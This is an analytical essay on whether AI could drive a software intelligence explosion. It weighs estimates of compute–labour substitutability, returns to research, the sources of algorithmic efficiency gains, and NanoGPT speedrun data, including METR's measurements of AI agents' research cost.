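No lab publishes its research compute year by year. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. They call the result their coarsest variable. The ratio also conflicts with Epoch AI's split of OpenAI's 2024 budget, in which final training runs took less than a tenth of R&D compute.

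The assumption matters most for the experiments version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments, whose effect the regression is supposed to measure, never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Training compute also appears on both sides of the equation and cancels out, leaving a regression of headcount on relative prices and training compute. The slope near zero then means only that headcount didn't vary with relative prices among lab-years with similar training compute, which is weak evidence about what experiments can replace.

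The same problem undermines an argument for preferring the experiments version. Whitfill and Wu point out that adding training compute to the baseline should not change the slope if the baseline is right. That would be a fair test with an independent measure of research compute. But here the added variable is three times the quantity the regression is meant to explain, so the slope would probably change even if the baseline were right.

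The estimates of training compute use public figures for notable models and repeat the previous year's figure for any year in which a lab released no major model. This method implies that OpenAI's research compute cost roughly $30 million a year in 2023 and 2024, but OpenAI spent about $1 billion on it in 2024. Underestimating by a constant factor would not matter, because a regression in logarithms absorbs it, but nobody knows whether the factor was constant.

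The headcounts come from PitchBook, a business data company, and combine researchers with sales, product and office staff. They still show how fast research staff grew if researchers' share of the total stayed the same, but it probably didn't once labs had products to sell to hundreds of millions of people. The totals are also uncertain, because since the end of 2023 market research companies have put OpenAI's headcount at about twice the number in press reports.

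The pay data are solid only for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, when financial statements gave total staff costs. For the rest, Whitfill and Wu used job postings, salary websites and news reports, and assumed that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay. They priced compute at the rental rate for the chips each lab was probably using. This understates the effective price for any lab that could not get as many chips as it wanted at that rate.

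Whitfill and Wu repeated the regressions in several ways:

| Version | σ with compute as the input | σ with near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 lab-years | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024, when AI may have begun to help | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, with the best pay data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Using only the pay differences that local wages predict | 2.77 | 0.13 |
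| With an adjusted price of compute | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The version with local wages is meant to deal with reverse causation. A lab that expands quickly may both bid up researchers' pay and buy more chips, which would look like substitution. Local wages are less likely to depend on one lab's plans, though in San Francisco they may depend on the AI boom as a whole.

The adjusted price reflects better algorithms, which make compute effectively cheaper by getting more out of each unit. This brings the baseline estimate below 1, within the range that Forethought considers likely. But the adjustment appears to change only the price, and better algorithms also increase the amount of effective compute per employee. Counting that increase as well should bring the estimate back above 1, because the adjustment doesn't change what labs spent, and compute's share of spending rose as compute got cheaper.

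The baseline is the more informative of the two estimates, but it has a weakness that none of these checks removes. Compute per employee and the price of labour relative to compute both rose over the decade, but other things changed too. Labs learned around 2020 that larger models reliably performed better, and investors became willing to pay for them. Either change would have led labs to buy more compute even if its price hadn't fallen, and the extra purchases would appear in the regression as substitution.

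### Elasticities borrowed from factories

Before there were any estimates for AI labs, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses the economists Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. The essay argues that complementarity this strong would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of "no good estimate of this key parameter" for AI research.

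Epoch AI added two arguments from the history of research. First, among the kinds of software it had studied, AI had both the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Second, programming libraries, AI coding tools and labour-saving laboratory equipment had already automated large parts of research without causing an explosion of discoveries. The first argument is hard to assess because the number of AI researchers also grew rapidly in the same years. The second, as Epoch AI notes, is better evidence that research tasks depend on one another than that research labour as a whole depends on compute.

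Forethought replied that an estimate from factories is weak evidence about AI labs. Economists' estimates of the elasticity for the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87. With equal weights on the two inputs, that range implies a maximum research speed of between about 2 and 100 times today's. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. One explanation, from the economist Chad Jones, is that a firm with a sudden surplus of workers can't use them well at first, but later finds production methods that suit its new mix of inputs. Forethought argues that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run elasticity might apply almost at once.

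This is plausible for coding and planning, which AI systems could reorganise as fast as they can think. It is less plausible where a lab has to find out by experiment how to work with fewer chips, because those experiments need chips too. Forethought also mentions the extreme case of an unlimited number of AI researchers who do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and so need no experimental compute. But AI researchers run on chips themselves, so they would still be using chips to do the arithmetic, only less efficiently.

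### Growth since AlexNet

Compute and research labour have grown unevenly, which is a further objection to strong complementarity between them. In the 13 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the boom in deep learning, the compute available for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold, while the labour devoted to frontier research grew only about 1,000- to 10,000-fold. Each researcher therefore has roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much compute as in 2012.

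According to the CES formula, if σ were 0.7, the value of a 1 percent increase in compute relative to a 1 percent increase in labour would have fallen by a factor of between 50 and 140 since 2012. A lab that was right to split its budget equally between the two in 2012 should now spend less than 2 percent of it on compute, but labs actually spend more on research compute than on researchers.

A defender of complementarity can answer by counting near-frontier experiments, which did not become more plentiful, instead of raw compute. If their number stayed level while effective labour grew tenfold, and σ is 0.7, a lab that began by splitting its research budget evenly between compute and labour would now spend about 73 percent of it on compute, which is close to what labs do spend. The objection is therefore strong evidence against the claim that raw compute is a poor substitute for labour,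 but only weak evidence against the same claim about near-frontier experiments.

Better tools are another possible answer. A researcher with modern software can direct thousands of chips at once, so effective labour has grown faster than headcount. But tools would have had to make each researcher at least 10,000 times as productive to keep the budget evenly split with σ at 0.7.

### Returns to research, with and without more chips

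Ho and Whitfill used similar data to estimate r, the returns to research. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency has improved at a steady rate. In that case, research output must grow just fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research output.

They took growth in inputs from OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The rates are in log points, the natural logarithm of the factor by which something grows in a year:

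| Quantity | Log points a year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| OpenAI's staff | 0.85 | 2.3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.1 | 3.0 |

Ho and Whitfill combined the inputs by weighting each by its share of research spending. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes compute's share 59 percent. When they counted only research staff, included pay in shares and used a broader measure of R&D spending, they got about 75 percent. They used the midpoint, 0.67, as compute's weight. With that weight, research output grew by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 log points a year, so r is 1.1/1.15, or 0.96.

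An r of 0.96 is just below the threshold of 1 for a software intelligence explosion, but it applies to years in which chips and staff grew together. If only labour grows and σ is 1, r is multiplied by labour's weight of a third, giving an effective return of 0.32, far below the threshold.

The estimate of 0.96 is uncertain enough that the true value of r could easily be above 1. OpenAI also drew on academic research, where staff and compute probably grew more slowly, so the true inputs may have grown less than the calculation assumes, which would raise r. But the compute figure is based on spending, and chips got cheaper, so compute probably grew faster than 1.3, which would lower r.

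Raising the 0.32 above 1 is much harder. If efficiency had risen sixfold a year instead of threefold, r would be about 1.56, but a third of that is only 0.52. Efficiency would have had to grow more than thirtyfold a year to reach the threshold with labour alone. This conclusion depends almost entirely on setting σ to 1. If σ is well above 1, the relevant figure is again close to 0.96.

### What a budget share can reveal

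If the last dollar spent on each input adds equally to research, as Ho and Whitfill's weights assume, a lab's spending shares show what a small increase in each input is worth today. They can't show how easily one input could replace the other, which σ measures, because any value of σ fits a single year's budget. Different values of σ imply different spending shares only when prices change. If the price of compute halved for a lab that spends 67 percent of its research budget on compute, that share would fall to 62 percent with σ at 0.7, stay at 67 percent with σ at 1, and rise to 80 percent with σ at 2.

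Even the marginal value is uncertain when a lab can't buy what it wants at the market price. Labs sign contracts for chips years ahead, and a lab that doubles its staff in a year has to use a lot of its best researchers' time for hiring and training. The market price then understates what the lab gives up to expand, and its budget reflects both what it wanted and what it could get.

### Pay and compute in 2026

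Newer figures are much larger, but they don't separate research from everything else. Epoch AI broke down spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, and compute for research and customers combined made up 57 to 70 percent of each company's total. It could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs.

Anthropic's preparations to go public have since filled part of that gap. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, gives an average cost of $107,000 per worker per month, which implies about 5,300 employees at nearly $1.3 million a year each. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If the staff and compute figures are for similar quarters, Anthropic spends nearly six times as much on compute as on people.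 Much of that compute serves customers, but if even a fifth of the spending went to research, research compute would cost more than the entire staff.

Compute spending is also growing faster than the workforce. Epoch AI finds that it is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, where headcount has grown about threefold a year, and threefold a year at OpenAI, where headcount has grown about 1.7-fold. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. A rising ratio of compute to staff while chips get cheaper suggests that compute can substitute for staff, as the baseline regression does. But the number of customers and the size of models grew too, so these totals can't answer the question the regressions left open.

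Money doesn't seem to be limiting Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's securities filing, it had $131 billion on hand and compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. It could pay for more chips or more researchers today. If it can't get either quickly, its current mix of the two is weaker evidence about σ than the cost-minimising method assumes.

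Budgets will also become harder to interpret as AI does more of the research. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. These agents do cognitive labour but run on chips, so companies are likely to record spending on them as compute. A lab that replaced half its engineers with agents would therefore appear more dependent on compute, even though it had replaced human labour with AI labour.

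### What very high pay shows

Labs pay their most sought-after researchers far more than the average employee, which shows that they expect a great deal from a few people. It doesn't show that ideas are scarcer than chips or that these researchers could replace compute, because having a lot of compute is itself a reason to pay them well. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on experiments, a researcher whose judgement makes those experiments 1 percent more productive is worth $100 million a year. At a lab with a hundredth of the compute, the same judgement would be worth $1 million.

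Labs may be paying researchers partly for their knowledge of which experiments worked at a rival. If so, high pay is partly payment for the compute the rival used to run those experiments, and pay would be highest where experiments are most expensive.

High revenue also raises pay. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic earned roughly $14 million in revenue per employee in May 2026 and OpenAI about $6.5 million, both more than any other technology company in the Forbes Global 2000. Companies with that much revenue per employee can afford to bid up pay whether their research is limited by computing power or by ideas.

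The pay gap between the best-paid researchers and everyone else is more informative than average pay. If labs mainly lacked people to write code, they would have little reason to pay a few researchers many times what they pay a competent engineer, since they could hire several engineers instead. The gap suggests that labs value research taste, which they can't get by adding ordinary staff. This supports the view that ideas limit progress, but it gives no reason to expect that hiring a thousand more programmers would speed progress up much.

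Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as a lab's best instead of its median employee. Their median answer was six times faster. If better researchers count only as more labour, that answer is incompatible with the elasticity borrowed from manufacturing. With σ at 0.7 and equal weights on compute and labour, even unlimited labour can't raise output more than about fivefold, and with a two-thirds weight on compute the limit is about 2.6 times. The survey is weak evidence, because it had only eight respondents, who were guessing about a hypothetical lab and judging the value of their own profession. But if they are even roughly right, either σ is higher than 0.7 or good researchers get more out of each chip-hour in a way that the formula leaves out.

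## Where the measured efficiency gains came from

Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that researchers' efforts cause this. But other estimates of the rate are several times higher, and part of the measured gain may come from running old ideas on ever larger clusters.

### How fast efficiency has improved

A researcher can measure an efficiency gain directly by training one series of models with an old method and another with a new one, increasing the compute from model to model within each series. The gain is the compute the old method needs to reach a given score, divided by the compute the new one needs to reach the same score. If the old method needs 3 × 10^24 operations and the new one needs 10^24, the gain is threefold.

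Outsiders can't run this test on frontier models, so most estimates rely on records of released models. One approach is to pick a level of ability and measure how fast the compute needed to reach it fell from year to year. Another is to fit an equation that relates a model's performance to its compute and release date.

The standard historical estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They found that the compute needed for a given performance in pre-training fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In December 2025 Ho and other colleagues put the rate at about sixfold, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. A review by Epoch AI collects these and other estimates and adds a best guess of its own:

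| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The ranges are wide because the data are poor. Companies rarely publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy before they can show a long trend. Comparing a single pair of models can also produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would improve more than 200 million-fold a year. More likely, Grok 4 used its compute inefficiently.

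Critics make the same objection to Scher's estimates, which range from 16-fold to about 60-fold a year depending on the method. They argue that if the first model to reach some level of ability was large and inefficient, an ordinary later model looks like a breakthrough. This probably explains some of the highest figures but not all, because the compute needed also fell 16- to 26-fold a year at several levels of ability where none of the models suspected of being inefficient appear.

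A larger problem is that Scher measured "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing result falls. Distillation helps followers much more than leaders, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to how fast a leading lab could improve on fixed hardware.

The equations also rest on an assumption, made by Ho and colleagues in 2024, that all labs had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill objected that they plainly don't, which could bias the result in either direction. For example, if small models become well known only when their software is unusually good, the equations will understate the effect of compute and overstate how fast software improves. Epoch AI concedes that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times lower than the 2024 estimate.

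### Taking a modern model apart

A tenfold gain every year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain a gain that large. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran experiments to find the source of the gains.

The researchers started with ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see how much it contributed. They took a small Transformer, the type of network behind almost all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older versions one at a time. These components included the optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters during training, and the method for marking word order. They then measured how much more compute each altered model needed to reach the same score.

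Most components saved less than a factor of two. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7-fold over an LSTM, the standard type of network before the Transformer. But the gains overlapped, and when Gundlach and colleagues tested all the changes at once, the total was only 7.9-fold. Generous published estimates for mixtures of experts, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens raise this to about 76-fold, but 22,000 is still almost 300 times larger.

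To find the rest, they trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: a modern Transformer, a "retro" Transformer with four components changed back to older versions, and an LSTM. An LSTM reads text in order and carries a running summary forward, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at every earlier word. For each kind of model they fitted the equation:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

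L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, and C is training compute. The 1.9 is the estimated loss that would remain even with a perfect model, because text is never fully predictable. A is a constant, and α determines how quickly extra compute reduces the rest of the loss.

| Model | α | Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 1,700 times |
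| Retro Transformer | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| LSTM | 0.067 | 31,000 times |

The two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate as compute increases, so most changes since 2017 save about the same proportion of compute at any size. The LSTM improves much more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. To reach one level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer. To reach a lower level, the Transformer needed roughly 30 times as much compute as it had for the first, and the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the Transformer.

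The other change whose value grew with scale was a new rule for dividing compute between the size of a model and the amount of text it trains on. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Kaplan, recommended spending most additional compute on size. Under their rule, a lab with 100 times the compute would build a model about 29 times as large and train it on only 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 DeepMind found, with a model called Chinchilla, that size and text should grow about equally, or roughly tenfold each in this example. The old rule wasted little compute in small runs but became more wasteful as runs grew.

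Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. At that scale the total gain since the LSTM is 3,360-fold:

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| The Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 12% |

The two scale-dependent innovations therefore account for 88 percent of the reconstructed gain. The reconstructed gain falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which better data or changes that weren't tested might explain.

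The total gain is much less certain than how it splits between the changes. The extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, so a small error in α has a large effect on the total. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference in α between the Transformer and the LSTM by 25 percent either way, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of it in every case. The comparison may also understate the LSTM's performance, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs.

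### What depends on scale, the gain or the discovery?

Scale dependence may mean that researchers get credit for gains that came from growing compute. It may also mean that researchers need large experiments to find the best ideas, though the evidence for this is considerably weaker.

At 10^16 operations, the methods of 2023 were only about 20 times as efficient as those of 2012, a gain of 1.3-fold a year. Using that rate in Ho and Whitfill's calculation would lower r from 0.96 to about 0.24. That estimate is too pessimistic for a leading lab. If the lab's compute stopped growing today, it would still be working at a scale at least a billion times larger, where a new idea that favours large runs would improve efficiency immediately. But the estimate shows how much of the historical rate of efficiency gains could depend on growing compute.

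The choice of baseline can exaggerate progress in the same way. Suppose a lab discovers nothing new and only trains a larger mixture-of-experts Transformer each year. Its models' efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year when each is compared with an LSTM of that year's size, according to Gundlach and colleagues. It doesn't grow at all when the baseline is a dense Transformer, because the lab's models are always twice as efficient as that baseline.

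Whether discovery needs large experiments is harder to judge. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago sorted innovations by whether their benefits appear in small models or only in large ones. They looked at which techniques lasted across generations of well-documented model families, and tested several on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three techniques that work at any size together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5. The techniques they classed as dependent on compute, above all the Transformer, cut it 10- to 50-fold or more in large models. Josephson attributes perhaps 99 percent of the historical gain to these compute-dependent techniques.

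The sorting combines whether an idea's advantage grows with scale and whether detecting it takes large experiments, but an idea can have the first property without the second. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, yet both the advantage and the difference in slope were already visible in the tiny models that Gundlach and colleagues trained. Their final experiments took three days on eight chips of a type that Nvidia introduced in 2017. Anyone who measures slopes as well as scores can therefore detect some scale-dependent ideas with little compute. But Gundlach's team knew in advance which architecture had won, and a lab choosing among hundreds of unproven ideas would still need larger runs to find out whether a promising slope continues.

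The Chinchilla rule is a similar case. OpenAI's 2020 recommendations were wrong partly because its experiments were too small, and partly because the team made mistakes in how it counted parameters and scheduled the start of training. Larger experiments exposed the error, though more careful analysis of small ones might have exposed much of it.

Other ideas seem to show no benefit at small scale. Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason at length, or to follow human preferences, would probably have been a waste of time. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many innovations do the opposite, looking good in small runs but disappointing in large ones. A lab that can't run the larger test can't tell these from the ones that work at scale.

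Josephson accepts that labs can identify promising ideas without constant frontier-scale runs. Experiments on dozens or hundreds of modern chips, guided by theory and research taste, probably give enough information. But experiments considered small now use more computing power than they once did, and only a well-funded lab can run many of them. This moderate version of the science account fits the evidence better than the claim that only near-frontier experiments are useful.

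### Better data

None of these experiments tested better training data, which may be the largest source of gains. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public collection of training text from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

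Better data improved efficiency 12-fold over the six years, and better models 3.7-fold. The two hardly interacted, so new data helped old models about as much as new ones. The 2019 dataset was about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 researchers were drawing on the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would make a model perform better.

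The gain from models is close to the 3.5-fold gain that Josephson's team measured for its own set of techniques, which makes both figures more believable. Together, data and models improved efficiency about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below the historical estimates, as we would expect for runs this small if efficiency gains grow with scale, but the test also left out all training after pre-training.

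Patel and Han warn that the 12-fold gain may not carry over to large models. A small model benefits a lot from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can absorb text of mixed quality. A lab that filters too strictly also has to train repeatedly on the same pages, which works less well than using more varied text. They also argue that efficiency is the wrong measure of work on models, because that work mainly made larger runs possible without the training breaking down.

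Gains from better data appear to support the software account. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could test many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing the results. Since the benefits showed up in runs of 10^19 operations, these tests can be run with little compute. The gains also help explain recent progress that scale dependence can't explain. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data the more likely reason.

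But some of the apparent gains from better data come from extra compute. Labs now use large models to write or rewrite training text for other models, and efficiency estimates normally count only the compute used to train the final model. If a lab uses 10^25 operations to generate text that halves the compute needed for a 10^25-operation training run, measured efficiency doubles even though total compute rises. Labs also spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks on which models practise during reinforcement learning, and much of that money pays for human work outside the lab.

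Some measured efficiency gains come from added compute, but the usual measures can also count researchers' work as growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* explains that engineers have to work hard to keep ever faster chips busy in ever larger clusters. DeepSeek's communication code is an example of this work. If a company's chips ran at 35 percent of their peak last year and still do after the cluster has grown tenfold, the usual measures show a tenfold rise in compute and no progress in software, even though the rise depended partly on engineers' work.

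### If labs measure progress every year

In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Forethought, 2026), Davidson accepts that scale dependence inflates estimates of r but argues that the effect is probably small. Davidson says the size of the error depends on how long a lab waits before measuring a gain.

In a software intelligence explosion, training compute would stay roughly fixed after a lab discovered a new method, so the relevant efficiency gain is the one at the scale of the lab's training runs at that time. If the lab measures the gain only after its training runs have become a thousand times larger, the result also includes the extra benefit that came from using more compute.

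Davidson guesses that AI companies compare each new model with their own methods from about a year earlier, using the old methods' scaling curve to calculate how much compute those methods would have needed to match the new model's performance. That curve already includes every earlier innovation, so a five-year-old idea that becomes more valuable with scale no longer counts as new progress. Only ideas from the past year can inflate the estimated efficiency gain, and by no more than compute grew that year.

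In this hypothetical example, a lab discovers a method that improves efficiency 2.5-fold at 10^25 operations, the size of its largest runs at the time. The table shows the gain the lab would measure later, depending on how strongly the gain grows with compute.

| Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by | Gain with compute fixed | Measured after compute triples | Measured after compute grows 1,000-fold |
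|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no scale dependence) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 20 |

Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, measuring a gain of 3.0 instead of 2.5 overstates r by about 20 percent, and measuring 8.4 makes r more than twice as large as it should be. The last row is closer to the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which more than doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. In that row, even a lab that measured every year would overstate r by more than a third.

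Davidson is probably right that frequent measurement removes most of the error, since few ideas depend on scale as strongly as the Transformer did. But nobody outside the labs knows whether they measure progress this way, and Davidson has asked them to publish the figures. Most public estimates of r use rates from long historical records, where the problem is worst, rather than the labs' own measurements. The argument is therefore a much better defence of the rumoured internal figures of tenfold a year than of the published figure of threefold.

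It also deals only with measurement. A method that would help only at ten times a lab's present scale adds nothing to a fixed-compute estimate, but the lab would also never benefit from it during an explosion with fixed hardware. Past growth in compute kept letting labs benefit from more of these methods, which would stop if hardware were fixed.

Epoch AI's review, published before Davidson's reply, weighs the same considerations but is more sceptical. Replacing threefold annual progress with tenfold would roughly double r in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, from 0.96 to 2. Scale dependence counts against an explosion, which the review concludes is less likely than its author thought before looking into it. The review estimates about a 15 percent chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year.

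### Anthropic's small training runs

A disclosure by Anthropic in December 2026 gives the best recent evidence on whether progress still depends on larger training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Kaplan led the 2020 work on scaling and is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

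According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the count includes reinforcement learning and other training after pre-training. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more compute. If a smaller model were distilled from one of these, its count would leave out the larger model's compute.

Still, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a writer on AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, took less than 10^26 operations and cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Mollick, quoted in Willison, 2025). If many of the much stronger models of 2026 also took less than 10^26 operations, growth in the final training runs can't explain most of their improvement, and scale-dependent innovations can't have gained much value from such limited growth. This supports the view that new methods and data, not just larger runs,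 produce today's gains.

Estimates based on pre-training miss some of those gains. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports, from Kaplan's data, that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pre-training loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan uses such cases to show how much reinforcement learning can add to a model that is no better at predicting text.

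Pre-training has been improving quickly too, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed sample of the company's own code had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Larger models and better methods both lower loss, so the curve can't show which caused the acceleration without data on the compute used to train each model.

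Anthropic may need a lot of compute for research even if each training run is small. At the price and efficiency of DeepSeek-V3's pre-training, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $160 million. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026 was close to $10 billion, enough for about 60 such runs. If a fifth of that went to research, it would have covered about 12 runs.

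A lab that tests 500 ideas, each with 2 percent of the compute used in its final training run, uses ten times as much compute on the tests as on the final run. Finding a method that reduces the compute needed for the final run may take many such tests, so the compute used for training can fall while the compute used for research rises.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that progress may speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, but that compute remains essential to that research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's total spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so its researchers probably had far more compute for experiments in 2026 than the year before. That increase may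 have contributed a good deal to the better methods behind its small training runs.

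## The NanoGPT speedrun, where experiments are cheap

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, makes it easier to see what labour alone achieves, because its experiments need so little computing power that a shortage of chips hardly holds anyone back.

Contestants train a small language model on eight Nvidia H100 chips, and whoever reaches a fixed loss fastest holds the record. The contest started from a copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Jordan (2024), who founded the contest, sets out its rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*. Contestants may change almost anything except the stream of training text, and they must submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck. Each record comes with its code, so the next contestant can build on it.

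By March 2026 a record run took 86 seconds. Willison (2026) quotes a training bill that works out to $24 an hour for a machine with eight of these chips, so a run costs less than 60 cents. Record runs in early 2025 used about 5 × 10^17 operations by the usual rule of thumb, and DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used about six million times as many.

### How fast the record fell

METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Contestants cut training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Training became about 15 times faster in the first eight months, when they were mostly applying methods that other researchers had already published. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to imported ideas, 3.0 to adapted ones and only 1.6 to ideas invented in the contest. These inventions therefore made training about 30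 percent faster each year, though they came from a few dozen people working mostly in their spare time.

According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record stayed near 3 minutes from January to July 2025 and then fell by a fifth in three months. Most of the speedrun's gains seem to have come from better algorithms. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that training got faster mainly because it needed fewer operations, and that better use of the chips played a minor role.

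### What an improvement costs in human work

In July 2026 METR estimated how much work these gains had taken. It interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the 82 records up to April. They estimated that they had spent 142 hours on six of those records, for a combined improvement of 9.8 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then scaled the results up by 58 percent to match the contributors' figures. This gave about 16 hours per 1 percent improvement since January 2025, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

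The cost of a 1 percent improvement hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the equation that Whitfill and Wu use for algorithmic progress, a constant cost means φ equals 1 and r, the returns to research, is infinite. METR doubts the cost would stay constant over a wider range, and one doubling of speed is too little to establish a trend. If the cost of a 1 percent improvement had doubled while the record halved, r would be only about 1.

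The data could plausibly hide an increase of that size. The AI model's estimates only loosely matched the contributors' own figures and covered only the work behind successful records. Nobody counted the hours people spent on failed attempts while the record stood still in 2025. METR's estimate also leaves out about 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over a year thinking and chatting about ideas.

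There is much less doubt about what limited the contestants. "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute," one of the two contributors said. Each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, often working on a single chip. If their time is valued at METR's assumed wage, computing made up about 7 percent of the cost of a typical record. They spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them tried about 30 ideas over three days before finding Paired Head Attention, a new attention mechanism that made training 3.1 percent faster.

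### Six agents against the human price

METR measured AI agents against the human cost. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as humans would for the same money. At larger budgets, humans achieve more for the same money. For example, if humans need $2,500 for each 1 percent improvement and an agent has gained 1 percent by the time it has spent $2,500, its horizon is $2,500.

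METR started six models from record 78 and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days, with access to 32 H100s. The gains in the agents' logs were inflated, because run times and losses vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look better by luck. METR reran each supposed improvement more than 40 times and found that GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no progress. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. The best two, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 and 1 percent faster, as much as one or two typical human contributions.

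The horizons depend heavily on the uncertain cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

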